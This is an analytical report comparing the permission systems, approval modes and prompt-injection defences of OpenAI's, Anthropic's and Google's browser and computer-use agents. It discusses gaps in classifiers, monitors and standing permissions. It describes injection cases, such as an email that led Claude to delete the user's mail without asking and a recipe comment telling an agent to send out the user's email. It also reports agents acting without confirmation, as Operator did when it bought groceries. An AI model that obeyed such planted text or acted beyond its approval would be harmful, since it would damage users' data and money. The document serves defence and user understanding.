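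These prompts are limits within OpenAI's software. Chrome's own permission request, which the user accepts when installing the extension, can include reading and changing all data on all websites. OpenAI advises against sending secrets through browser tasks unless the task needs them and the user is "present to review each prompt". OpenAI assumes closer attention from the user here than it does for the cloud browser.

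Users can also let the agent use desktop programs. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* gives the examples of finding over-budget categories in a spreadsheet and starting a playlist in Spotify. The user chooses which programs ChatGPT may operate and can later remove programs from the always-allowed list.

The ChatGPT desktop app also has a built-in browser, separate from Chrome. In this browser, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT must ask the user immediately before sending sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the website or the task. It must also explain what it would share, where the information would go and why. This addresses a weakness of standing permissions, since a traveller who approved a booking site on Monday to compare hotels hasn't agreed to send it a passport number on Friday.

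OpenAI adds that a website's own instructions can't authorise such sharing. That is the correct rule against prompt injection, but the model still has to apply it to text that an attacker has disguised as something else.

### Dots

Unlike the agents described so far, which start with a request from the user, Dots can start on their own. OpenAI at first offered them only to Pro subscribers. On 2 December it extended them to Plus, its $20-a-month plan (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

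OpenAI says that when the user isn't there, a dot "looks for ways to help in the background" (quoted in Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). OpenAI calls this proactive research. The dot reads the connected apps with read-only tools, which can open an email but can't answer one. An early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved it.

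Ortiz, who had long been sceptical of such agents, set up a dot with little more than a tap in the phone app. Without further input, it began sending notifications about things it had detected, and Ortiz found them impressive.

So a dot can look for work and prepare it unprompted, but it needs the user's approval before sending the result to anyone else. How far this holds depends partly on the user. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users, "You choose what it can do on its own". *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), which OpenAI published at launch, describes two further controls: Custom Rules, in which users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. A freelancer might let a dot draft invoices freely but insist on seeing each one before it is sent.

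Approving unrequested work is harder than approving requested work. A person who ordered size 42 shoes can check the confirmation against the order. The tester hadn't asked for the invoice, so he had to remember or look up whether he had already billed the publication and what the right amount was. If the dot had missed an earlier invoice in another mailbox, he wouldn't have noticed by glancing at the new one.

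Proactive research also changes the user's exposure to prompt injection. With the cloud browser, a malicious email has no effect until the user starts a task that leads the agent to read it, whereas a dot may read it unprompted. The read-only tools limit the immediate damage, so the attacker would need the email to influence a later action by the dot, which the check or the user would then have to catch. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk but don't remove it.

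Since 2 December, dots have also been able to sign in with passwords saved in ChatGPT's password manager or 1Password. When a dot requests a sign-in, the user checks the address and approves it. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. With 1Password, the AI model doesn't see the password. Xcelcor, a security news site, recommends checking the cloud browser settings first, because they control which websites a dot may open. A user who chose "Always allow" for an earlier research task might want to change it back.

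Less than five months earlier, OpenAI's cloud browser did not accept password managers. Approving a saved login takes much less work than typing a password and a code, so it is easier to do without thinking. The approval may also last longer than the user intends, because a dot continues after its first task is done.

Users can't watch such an agent continuously, and OpenAI doesn't ask them to. The December update added an activity view that shows a dot's background work and lets the user stop or redirect it. The user can also pause the dot entirely. These controls are useful to someone who checks the view, but a mistake made overnight will usually be over before anyone does.

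### ChatGPT Wallet

For purchases, OpenAI built a stricter check. It launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, initially for adult Pro subscribers in the United States, and extended it to American Plus users on 2 December. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card*, describes how a purchase works:

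1. The user adds a card, which they have to do only once.
2. A dot helps to prepare a purchase.
3. The user reviews the items, the total and the card.
4. The user approves with a security check, such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan.
5. The payment network issues a payment token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date.

Neither the dot nor the shop ever has the real card details. More importantly, the network issues the token only after the user has approved, so a model that fails to ask, as Operator did when it bought the eggs, has no token to pay with.

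This protects only purchases that go through Wallet. If the user has let a dot sign in to a grocery site where their card is already saved, the dot may not need a token to buy something there. The safeguard then depends again on whether the model asks for confirmation first, much as it did on Instacart in February 2025.

Like watch mode, a fingerprint or face check can establish only that the user is there. Some errors on the screen would be hard to miss, such as a total of $31.43 for a dozen eggs. A wrong shoe size or delivery date is easier to overlook, and a user who misses it will still have approved the purchase.

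That approval could matter in a dispute because it records what the user allowed the dot to buy. When Visa and OpenAI announced their plans for agent payments in June, Fortune (2026) reported that Visa would decide disputes by essentially its usual rules, based on whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Users keep their card's protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, and the shop still handles returns.

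Under those rules, Wallet's record should help a customer if the shop charged more than the total they approved. It would probably hurt a customer who approved the wrong item by mistake, because it would show that item and a successful fingerprint scan. That customer may have a better chance with the shop's returns policy.

OpenAI expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent", according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). Instead of being asked about every purchase, users would approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. OpenAI says biometric checks and clear records of authorisation would still play a part. *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (Axios, 2026) describes a similar plan from June, under which users would be able to set spending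 caps, restrict the agent to certain merchants and require approvals, while Visa handled fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds.

Limits of this kind cap how much an agent can lose, but they don't ensure that it buys the right thing. A $50 grocery limit would have let Operator buy Fowler's eggs without asking him to confirm. Many people may accept an occasional $31 mistake if they never have to approve the weekly shop, but they would then need to check their purchases afterwards, while they could still cancel or return them.

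## Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork

Anthropic released its first computer-use agent as a beta for developers in October 2024 and left most of the precautions to them. In its documentation, Anthropic advised them to run the agent in a virtual machine or container isolated from the rest of the computer, deny it access to passwords, and limit it to approved websites. It also told them to have a person confirm decisions with real consequences, such as payments.

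Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork brought similar agents to people who mostly wouldn't know how to set up a virtual machine. These products rely more on permissions, and since 2026 Anthropic has increasingly used an automated check to grant them in the user's place.

### The Chrome pilot

Claude in Chrome began on 26 August 2025 as an extension for 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan. It works in the user's own browser with their existing logins, so it started with access that Operator's users had to grant one login at a time.

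Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes two kinds of permission. Users could grant or revoke access to each website, and Claude asked them before taking high-risk actions such as publishing, buying something or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked financial, adult and pirated-content sites. Users could choose an experimental "autonomous mode", which kept certain safeguards only for highly sensitive actions.

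One of Anthropic's own test attacks tried to bypass the confirmations. An email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no additional confirmation was required. While working through the inbox, Claude selected the user's emails and deleted them without asking. Anthropic's new defences later stopped this attack.

Over the next four months, the extension needed progressively less of the user's attention. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* record that from 16 September Claude could keep working after the user switched tabs, and that from 29 September it could send a notification when it needed permission. On 24 November Anthropic added scheduled tasks and an option to approve a plan once and let Claude carry out the whole workflow within that plan. By 18 December, when the extension reached all paying subscribers,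 a user's main duty could be to read one plan at the start.

### Three permission modes

Anthropic took the extension out of beta in the summer of 2026 and turned its side panel into a session of Claude Cowork, so a task started in a browser tab can continue in the desktop or phone app. The user chooses one of three permission modes:

- **Manually approve**, or Manual, asks the user before each action.
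- **Automatically approve**, or Auto, has an automated action review check each action and involves the user only when needed.
- **Skip all approvals**, or Skip, neither asks the user nor checks actions automatically. Anthropic recommends it only for people who completely trust every app, file and action involved.

Manual works differently in the two versions of the side panel. In the classic version, which users can switch back to, Claude still presents a plan that lists the websites it will use and the approach it will take. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works independently within it, but asks before it visits another site, downloads a file or enters sensitive information. In the Cowork panel, Claude doesn't present a plan. It may ask a question or two, then starts work and requests approval as it goes.

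Suppose a user wants Claude to collect the amounts and dates from invoices on five suppliers' websites. In the classic panel, they could check the five addresses in Claude's plan at the start and then mostly let Claude work. In the Cowork panel, they might have to approve dozens of clicks or choose "Allow all for this website" five times. A plan shows the whole task better, while a separate request shows exactly what is about to happen. The user's duty therefore differs between the panels, even though it has the same name in both.

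Auto is the default in the Cowork side panel, and if the user picks another mode, the panel keeps that choice for later sessions. According to *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Anthropic is also making Auto the default for individual subscribers and Team plans in the newest version of the app, which merges Cowork with ordinary chat. The permission setting in that version offers only Auto and Manual.

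Enterprise customers start in Manual, except in the Chrome side panel, where they start in Auto unless an administrator changes it. The exception is odd because web pages are a main source of prompt injection, and the panel works in a browser where employees are already signed in. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that administrators can remove Auto or just stop new tasks from starting in it. Those who leave it on can limit the agent to a list of approved websites.

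### How Auto replaces the user's approval

In Auto, an action goes through the following steps:

1. Claude prepares an action, such as opening a website or typing into a form.
2. A classifier, a separate model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, compares the action with the user's original request. It also looks for signs of prompt injection or data theft.
3. If the action passes, Claude performs it without asking.
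4. If the action fails, the software blocks it. Claude then looks for a safer way to finish the task or pauses and asks the user.
5. If Claude keeps running into blocks, it returns to asking for permission at every step.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a different safeguard, which uses probes to scan pages and emails for likely attacks. When a probe detects one, the software warns Claude to treat the text with suspicion and, if necessary, to check with the user before acting.

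This arrangement addresses the problem in the mailbox attack. Even if Claude accepts a message saying that no confirmation is required, the classifier still compares the deletion with the user's request, and deleting the inbox would not match a request to summarize it.

Vague requests, which OpenAI warned ChatGPT agent users against, weaken this check too, because "Sort out my inbox" could cover deleting many emails. The classifier may also miss ordinary mistakes. An agent that copies last month's invoice into this month's budget is doing the kind of thing the user requested, and the wrong figure doesn't suggest an attack. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions and advises users to write specific prompts.

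Anthropic's documents are also not entirely clear about which actions the classifier reviews. Its permissions guide says that "every action still gets reviewed before it happens". Its August 2026 announcement, *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, instead describes a check before "anything consequential", such as submitting a form, sending a message or downloading a file. Perhaps the classifier reviews every action and the announcement mentions only the most important ones. The difference would matter to users for small steps, such as following a link, that can still expose data.

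Anthropic offers Auto mainly because it interrupts people less while keeping some oversight. Fewer interruptions could also lead people to read the remaining requests more carefully. Before release, Anthropic had outside security experts try to get dangerous actions past the check. In August, Anthropic's guide warned that the extra checking used up more of a subscriber's usage limit than the other modes did, but Anthropic had removed this warning by November.

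But Anthropic doesn't present the check as a full replacement for the user. It advises people to "stay close and review what Claude does", or to consider going back to Manual, for work involving money, messages sent in the user's name or important files. Anthropic's advice for Cowork is broader. It recommends Manual for sensitive accounts, actions that are hard to undo, and any tool or website the user hasn't used before.

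So a user in the default mode still has to sort tasks by their stakes. This is easy for a bank transfer but harder for the invoices, which look like harmless reading until one supplier's website requires the user to accept new terms before it will show the bill. Taken literally, the advice about new websites would also return people to Manual for much of their ordinary browsing. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* recommends notifications so that people can "focus on other work". Someone who does so will not be close by when the stakes change, and will depend on the classifier to detect the change.

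The last step of the sequence has a similar problem. Involving the user after repeated blocks makes sense, because the blocks may mean that Claude is under attack or has misunderstood the task. But the user has not been following the work, so they have to judge individual actions without knowing what led to them. They would do better to review the session before approving anything, or to restart the task.

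### Permissions for connected apps

Cowork can also work through connectors, which link Claude to services such as Gmail or Slack. Each connector contains tools for particular operations, such as reading a message or sending one. Users can set a permission for each tool, and its effect depends on the mode:

| Permission for the tool | Manual | Auto | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs, usually without the automated check | Runs |
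| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless the check flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |

Two of these combinations could easily surprise people. In Auto, a tool marked "Needs approval" generally doesn't need the user's approval, because the classifier can approve it instead. "Always allow" removes both the approval request and the classifier check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. A user who picks "Always allow" to avoid interruptions in Manual and then switches to Auto has less protection for that tool than if they had left it on "Needs approval".

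Anthropic is still introducing "Always ask", a setting for users who want to see every email before it goes out. The user's answer replaces the automated check, so there is no second check if the user approves something carelessly. The setting covers only the chosen tool, so Claude may be able to get the same information through a different one without asking. If the user later selects "Always allow" in a chat, that overrides "Always ask".

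Organisations on Team and Enterprise plans have a stricter default. For each task, members must approve any connector tool that can change data, even if they previously chose to always allow it. Administrators can relax this rule.

### Actions that need permission and actions Claude may not take

Whatever the mode, Claude in Chrome is supposed to get the user's explicit permission before it does any of the following:

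- change permission settings;
- grant an authorisation, such as letting another app into an account;
- enter potentially sensitive information into a website;
- permanently delete something, including emails, files and messages.

Anthropic prohibits other actions even with permission:

- making purchases or other financial transactions;
- creating accounts;
- handling sensitive credit card or identity data;
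- downloading files from untrusted sources;
- giving investment or financial advice;
- trading or making investments;
- modifying system files;
- carrying out instructions found in emails or web content.

The final item presumably applies only to instructions that the user hasn't endorsed. Taken literally, it would prevent a user from asking Claude to do what a colleague's email requests.

Permanent deletion moved from the prohibited list to the permission list between the end of August and mid-November 2026. Users can now have Claude empty the trash, but they also have to recognise deletions suggested by an attacker, which they could previously expect Claude to refuse.

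### Where the rules conflict

Skip mode is hard to reconcile with the permission list. Anthropic says that in this mode Claude doesn't pause to ask and nothing automatically checks its actions, yet the four actions above need permission "regardless of your permission mode". The two statements can't both be literally true for a permanent deletion in Skip.

Skip may turn off the routine requests and the separate classifier, while Claude itself still stops before the four listed actions. Connector tools set to "Always ask" work roughly like this, since Anthropic built Claude to ask before using them even in Skip. Or Skip may remove the stops before the four listed actions too, and Anthropic may have written the list with the other two modes in mind.

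The early November version of Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* said that Claude always asked before permanently deleting files, "in any mode". By 24 November Anthropic was saying that Claude asks "by default", and that this protection doesn't cover computer use. The first reading fits more of the documentation, but the change in wording is a reason for anyone turning on Skip to prepare for the second, because they could lose files if they guess wrong.

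The rules on purchases conflict more clearly. Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from making purchases, but also lists them among the actions for which users remain responsible. The August 2026 announcement of the new side panel says Claude "still asks" before a purchase, and the extension's Chrome Web Store listing, *Claude*, also says it will ask for approval.

These statements could fit together in several ways. The prohibition on purchases may depend on the model's training, which can fail, and the user would then be responsible for a purchase Claude should not have made. Anthropic warns that similar limits on desktop computer use "aren't absolute". The responsibility list may also be general wording, since the same entry appears in the guidance for Cowork. Neither explanation accounts for the promise to ask before buying. That promise may be left over from the 2025 pilot, when Claude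 did ask, or it may be accurate, in which case the prohibited list is out of date.

The answer affects what a user can safely leave open. A person who trusts the prohibition might leave Claude unattended to compare prices in a shop where their card is saved, much as Fowler did with Operator. Until Anthropic settles the wording, it is safer to supervise such a task or use a shop account with no saved card.

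Anthropic blocked financial websites in the pilot, but according to its safety guidance of late November 2026, Claude asks for permission before accessing them. Earlier that month, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* still listed banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges as blocked. Anthropic most likely relaxed the rule and didn't update every page.

If so, the user now makes a decision that the software used to make. Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, so a user who follows that advice would usually refuse the request. A user who lets Claude into their bank's site to find one payment also exposes whatever else is on the screen, because Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in.

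### The built-in browser and its logins

Anthropic recommends using a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. In August 2026 it added a similarly separate built-in browser to the Cowork desktop app, which can't access the tabs, bookmarks or passwords in the user's regular browser. Cowork uses the built-in browser by default unless the user already has Claude in Chrome.

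Claude Cowork's built-in browser starts without any logins, but the first time it opens, it offers to import cookies from the user's usual browser. Accepting can undo most of the separation between the two browsers in a few clicks. According to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, every site on the import list starts selected, and the user has to clear the ones they don't want. The list puts banking, email and sign-in provider sites first and labels them.

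Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* described the opposite default at launch, with banking, email and single sign-on sites left out of the import unless the user chose to include them. Someone who clicked straight through would have kept Claude out of their bank at launch, but would let it in under the November version. The labels help people who read the list, but the earlier default also protected those who didn't. Sign-in providers deserve particular care because one such account can give access to many other websites.

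If the user signs in to an account in the built-in browser, it stays available to Claude in later Cowork sessions on that computer. Claude asks before it acts on a site for the first time, which gives the user another chance to keep it out of an account they imported by accident.

For Claude in Chrome, people who use the password manager 1Password on a Mac have a narrower option. When a task reaches a login page, 1Password shows which login Claude is requesting, and the user can approve it, choose another or refuse. They confirm with a fingerprint or face scan. According to Anthropic, Claude never sees the password; the same is true of OpenAI's dots. Because the user approves one account when a task needs it, they know why Claude needs access, whereas with a cookie import they have to decide before there is any task to judge the request by.

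### Scheduled tasks

Cowork's scheduled tasks run hourly, daily or weekly in Anthropic's cloud, even when the user's computer is off. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the feature launched on 25 February 2026 and moved to the cloud on 7 July. Anthropic suggests uses such as a daily summary of Slack messages or a weekly report compiled from several documents.

Because nobody is watching while scheduled tasks run, Anthropic asks users to oversee them before and after each run. It advises users to start with low-risk tasks, to avoid scheduling anything that sends messages, makes purchases, uses sensitive files or is otherwise hard to undo, and to check the result after each run. The software generally doesn't enforce this advice, but it does prevent scheduled tasks from using bank accounts linked through Claude's Personal Finance feature.

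Each scheduled task has its own approval mode. According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, a task that needs a tool set to "Always ask" may wait for the user's answer or finish without the tool. Waiting only delays the work, but finishing without the tool may be worse, because a Monday report could arrive on time with one source missing, and a reader who doesn't know what should be in it might not notice.

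Users can avoid this by choosing "Allow for all scheduled runs" when Claude asks. This gives standing permission for runs when they will be away, and it may cover many more actions than the one they are approving. That seems sensible for a tool that reads a calendar, but it would defeat the purpose of "Always ask" for one that sends email.

### Computer use on the desktop

Since March 2026, Cowork has also been able to operate programs on the user's own computer. Claude tries a connector first, then a browser, and uses the screen only if neither works. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that there is no sandbox, or protective barrier, between Claude and the user's applications, although Anthropic advised developers in 2024 to put one there.

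The main control is that Claude asks permission before it first uses each app. Anthropic blocks investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps by default. Users can block others, and Anthropic suggests blocking healthcare, banking and dating apps.

These permissions have gaps. If Claude clicks a link in an email program, the page may open in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. An approved program can also open, change or delete files outside the folders that the user has connected to Cowork. Approving a file manager therefore gives Claude much more access than approving a calculator, although the two requests may look alike.

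Anthropic tells users to monitor this work, especially early on, but also advertises that Claude keeps going while they step away. On recent Macs, Claude works in background windows, which lets people do other things but makes its actions easier to miss. For Cowork in general, Anthropic concedes that users can't check every command. It asks them to look for patterns instead, such as Claude opening files they didn't mention or going beyond the task. This is more realistic than approving each click, but someone still has to look at the screen.

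### What the attack rates measure

Anthropic has published several success rates for prompt injection. The headline rates fell from 23.6% in August 2025 to under 0.08% in November 2026, but they come from different tests.

| Published | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases from 29 scenarios, with Claude for Chrome in autonomous mode | 23.6% before new defences, 11.2% with them |
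| November 2025 | An attacker that adapts its methods, with 100 attempts in each environment | Opus 4.5: 8.0% alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| By late August 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5: 17.6% alone, 16.7% with the best safeguards of November 2025. Opus 5: 3.8% alone, 0% with probes and the action classifier |
| November 2026 | An internal test combining known effective techniques | Opus 4.8 with current safeguards: under 0.08% |

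Opus 4.5 appears in two of these tests. With Anthropic's safeguards of November 2025, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it in one test and 16.7% in the other. Stronger attacks in the second test probably account for most of the gap, though differences in how the model was run may account for part of it. Measured attack success can therefore differ about twelvefold without any change in the model's defences.

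The tests also count different things. The 2025 pilot used 123 cases, so a single success would give a rate of 0.8%, ten times the figure published in November 2026. A rate below 0.08% requires either many more attempts or a test in which no attack succeeded. In the November 2025 test, Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model encountered, because an agent sometimes never opens the page that contains one.

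A persistent attacker can pose a considerable risk even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If each attempt had a 1.4% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.08%, the chance would be about 8%. These figures are only illustrative because real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one wording will often resist a similar one.

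The under-0.08% figure is for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. Anthropic has since released several other models, so the figure may not apply to the one a subscriber uses today. On the harder test, Fable 5 had a rate of 0.3% with all safeguards on, and Anthropic's manual review found that every success was in a low-severity scenario.

The harder test alone gives the best evidence of progress, because it set old and new systems against attacks from the same collection. The attack success rate was 16.7% for the old model and safeguards and between zero and 0.3% for the newer ones. Willison (2025) had called the pilot's 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such agents should be released without completely reliable protection. Anthropic didn't recommend autonomous mode at the time, but a year later it made Auto the default. The newer results partly justify that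 decision, although they fall short of the complete reliability Willison wanted.

These tests are less informative about the rest of the user's work because they all involve an attacker, whereas Fowler's eggs and the wrong email recipient in OpenAI's trial came from ordinary mistakes. An automated check that stops every known injection could still approve a well-written message to the wrong client.

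## Google's auto browse and Gemini Spark

Google's first browser agent, Project Mariner, could type, scroll and click only in the browser's active tab. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Hassabis (2024) described this limit as one way to keep people involved, along with asking users for final confirmation before sensitive actions such as purchases. Users could see what the agent was doing, but they couldn't read another tab while it worked.

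A later version removed that restriction. Google's *How to use Project Mariner* describes up to ten tasks running at once on virtual machines. Users could watch a task in a live view, replay its steps, or open a "Needs attention" list of tasks awaiting their answer. Nobody can follow ten live views closely, so most people would have relied on the list, which included only tasks that Mariner had flagged as needing help. Google warned that Mariner "may not always prompt for confirmation" and told users to supervise important tasks closely.

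Google shut Mariner down on 4 May 2026 and directed users to Gemini Agent, according to APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026). Gemini Agent worked in a remote browser that users opened from the Gemini app. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* explains that the agent drew up a plan and the user confirmed or declined its tasks individually or all at once. In one of Google's examples, the agent fills in a coffee order so that the user only has to confirm it.

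Auto browse, launched in January 2026, works in the user's own copy of Chrome. Google first offered it to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States. It reached their Android phones in August (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*). In December, Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*).

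### How a task runs

Suppose a user wants a hotel in Denver for under $150 a night. Under Google's August 2026 instructions, the task goes as follows:

1. The user describes the task to Gemini in Chrome.
2. Gemini presents a plan. The user checks that it has understood the request, the open page and any personal information correctly.
3. The user clicks "Start Task", and an icon marks the tab in which the agent is working.
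4. If the agent needs the user, a notification appears at the top of the browser.
5. The user confirms an action, allows a sign-in, or clicks "Take over task" and does the step in the tab.
6. After a takeover, the user clicks "Resume" or "Give back task", and the agent continues.

The user can also take over without being asked, or stop the task by pressing a button or closing the tab. The sites the agent visited appear in Chrome's history with a special icon. This makes the agent's work easier to check than in Atlas, which left the agent's visits out of the history.

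The plan lets the user catch a misunderstanding, such as the wrong dates, before the agent acts. It gives the user less control over which sites the agent visits. Google notes that Gemini chooses the sites and may share personal information with them, so a user who clicks "Start Task" may be allowing it to give their phone number to a booking site they have never heard of. OpenAI and Anthropic let users allow or block individual websites. For auto browse, Google describes only one switch, "Let Gemini browse for you", which turns the whole feature on or off.

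### Takeover and confirmation

Google divides the steps that need the user into two lists:

| Step | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Finalizing a financial transaction | Takes over |
| Accepting terms of service | Takes over |
| Creating an account | Takes over |
| Starting a task | Confirms |
| Sending a communication | Confirms |
| Modifying the user's data | Confirms |
| Submitting a web form | Confirms |
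| Scheduling an event | Confirms |
| Opening a site with highly sensitive financial or health data | Confirms |

The agent makes the click after a confirmation, while the user makes it in a takeover. Google doesn't explain how it divides steps between the two, but the three takeover steps all commit the user to an outside company, by paying it, accepting its contract or opening an account with it. Google seems to have become stricter about such steps, because Mariner asked only for confirmation before accepting terms of service or finalising a financial transaction.

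Takeover is more work for the user than confirmation, but it is a better check on a purchase. The user has to go to the shop's page and find the button, where they can see the order itself. A confirmation might show only the agent's own summary, and Operator's summary of Fowler's grocery bill was almost $12 too low.

A single task can include actions from both lists. A new patient booking a dentist's appointment might have to take over to create an account and then approve the form with the appointment details. Some actions are also hard to assign to either list. Google said in its launch announcement that, for social media posts, auto browse would either ask for confirmation or have the user finish the task, but it didn't say which.

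Google says only that Gemini "may ask" for takeovers, which is as tentative as its language on confirmations. Gemini can also err by requesting a takeover for a step it can normally do, so a request doesn't always mean that the step is sensitive.

The confirmation for sensitive sites should be more dependable. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the software compares the destination with a fixed list of sites, such as those that handle banking transactions or personal medical information. The content of a malicious page can't affect this check, but Google's list might omit some sensitive sites, such as a small clinic's booking page. The user also has to be present only when the agent enters the site, whereas Operator's watch mode required them to stay.

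### From April to August

Google's April 2026 instructions did not include the plan. By late July, Google had added it and put "Starting a task" on the confirmation list. The other entries on both lists stayed the same.

Over the same months, Google described a broader use of personal information. In April it warned that auto browse could share information from the user's chat with websites, and that connected apps could give the agent access to private data. By July Google said the agent also worked across users' open tabs and used their preferences and previously shared details. In August it added an explicit reminder that auto browse can reach any site the user is signed in to.

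So the plan gave users a new duty at about the time the agent began to draw on more of their data, and that duty includes checking the data. For the Denver hotel, a user might notice that Gemini intends to book under an old address. Users see the plan once, before the agent has seen most of the pages it will use. If a hotel's form later has a field for a date of birth, they have to rely on the confirmation shown before the agent submits the form.

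### Signing in

Auto browse uses the person's own browser, so it often doesn't need to sign in. When it does, it can ask for permission to use Google Password Manager, which signs in without giving Gemini the password.

This is a standing permission. The site goes on a list called "Gemini can sign in for you", which Google describes as sites that Gemini may sign in to automatically. A user who lets the agent into an electricity account to check one bill may therefore have let it in for later tasks too. Deleting the site from the list in the password manager's settings should prevent another automatic sign-in, but presumably doesn't end an open session, so a careful user would also sign out of the site.

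### The checks that run without the user

Some of Chrome's safeguards don't involve the user. Parker described them in December 2025, shortly before auto browse launched. They deal mainly with prompt injection, which is hard for users to spot.

Suppose a user asks the agent to read a recipe and put the ingredients in a cart at an online grocer. In the comments under the recipe, an attacker has left instructions to open the user's email and send its contents to another site. The model that plans the agent's actions has to read the page, so it may read the comment too. Google trains this model on known attacks and directs it to give the user's instructions priority over text on the page. If that fails, several other checks could still stop the attack:

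- **A prompt injection classifier** examines every page the agent sees. It blocks actions based on content that it judges to be a deliberate attack.
- **Origin sets** restrict the agent to sites that are relevant to the task. It may only read some of them, such as the recipe site, while it may also click and type on others, such as the grocer's. A separate component decides which sites belong in each set, and the planning model can't add one without its approval. The email site has no place in a grocery task.
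- **An address check** limits the web addresses that the model writes itself to known, public ones. Otherwise, an attacker could have the model put private information into a link and send it out just by opening that link.
- **The User Alignment Critic**, a second model built with Gemini, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and vetoes those that don't serve it.

The critic receives a description of the proposed action but none of the unfiltered web content, so the attacker's comment can't reach it directly. If the planning model proposes opening the mailbox, the critic only has to check whether that helps to buy the ingredients. After a veto, the planning model receives feedback and tries something else. If it keeps failing, it can return control to the user.

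Origin sets also limit what the agent reads. The design withholds advertisements from the model if they come from sites unrelated to the page. In December 2025 this was only partly in place, because Google's first version tracked the sites where the agent could act but not the separate set of sites it could only read.

Google uses the critic in addition to user approvals, whereas Anthropic's Auto mode uses a similar check in place of many of them. An action that passes Google's critic may therefore still require the user to confirm it or take over. This interrupts the user more often, but an error by the critic alone won't cause the agent to send a message or pay for an order.

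Because the critic is isolated, it has less information about the page than the model it checks. Suppose the attacker instead posts a fake review on the grocer's own site, urging the agent to choose a particular $40 olive oil. The critic might well approve, because adding olive oil to the cart serves the user's goal and the agent may click on the grocer's site. The classifier could catch the review, but Google concedes that it can't flag everything. If it missed the review, the next safeguard would be the user looking at the cart before paying.

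Google tests these defences with automated attacks. It concentrates on routes that reach many people, such as social media posts and advertisements, and on lasting harm, such as stolen credentials. It also offers up to $20,000 to outside researchers who demonstrate serious breaches. Parker doesn't give a success rate for the attacks, so the results can't be compared with Anthropic's. The design gives good reason to expect the mailbox attack to fail more often than it would against the planning model alone, but it doesn't show how much more often.

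### Who does the monitoring

Even with these checks, Google ranks the user's monitoring as the most important protection and says the safeguards "aren't intended to replace your monitoring". It says users should be especially watchful when a task is important, when a mistake could cause a problem, when the agent is signed in to a site with financial, legal or medical information, or when it uses connected apps such as Google Workspace.

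The product doesn't make it easy to watch every task. An Ultra subscriber can request up to 200 tasks a day, and Chrome can run more than one at a time. If each task took five minutes, watching all 200 one after another would take almost 17 hours. Google also promotes Chrome's side panel as a way to keep working in one tab while Gemini handles something else, and the notifications are useful mainly to people who have stopped watching. The software suits what Feng and colleagues call an approver, although the help page describes a more attentive role.

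Ordinary auto browse at least works in a tab on the user's own computer, where they can look at it. Gemini Spark's work is less closely tied to a tab the user can see.

### Spark and the remote browser

9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolls out to Google AI Ultra in the US* described Spark at its launch in May 2026 as a "24/7 personal agent". At first it could browse only in a remote cloud browser. On 30 July Google connected it to auto browse, so it could also use desktop Chrome, with the user's logged-in accounts and saved passwords, for errands such as scheduling apartment viewings (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026, *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*). By October Google was moving Spark into the main Gemini chat, where a "Task" button sits beside "Chat" (Li, 2026, *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*).

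Chrome asks the user for permission the first time Spark tries to use it on a device. After that, Spark asks for confirmation before each task that involves browsing. If a user approves a search for apartment viewings, watches Spark fill in the first form, and then closes the laptop, Spark may continue in the remote browser. Google doesn't mention asking the user again before the switch, so approving a task in Chrome may also mean letting Spark continue it unattended in the remote browser.

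The user can still follow the work from another device. They can open the remote browser from the task's panel in the Gemini web app, see the page and take over. But the tab they were watching is no longer in front of them, so they have to check on the task themselves.

Spark's remote browser is separate from the user's Chrome and doesn't inherit its logins. According to Google's instructions in August, a task in the remote browser would stop at a sign-in page until the user took over. If the apartment site requires an account, Spark should therefore wait for the user before sending anything from that account.

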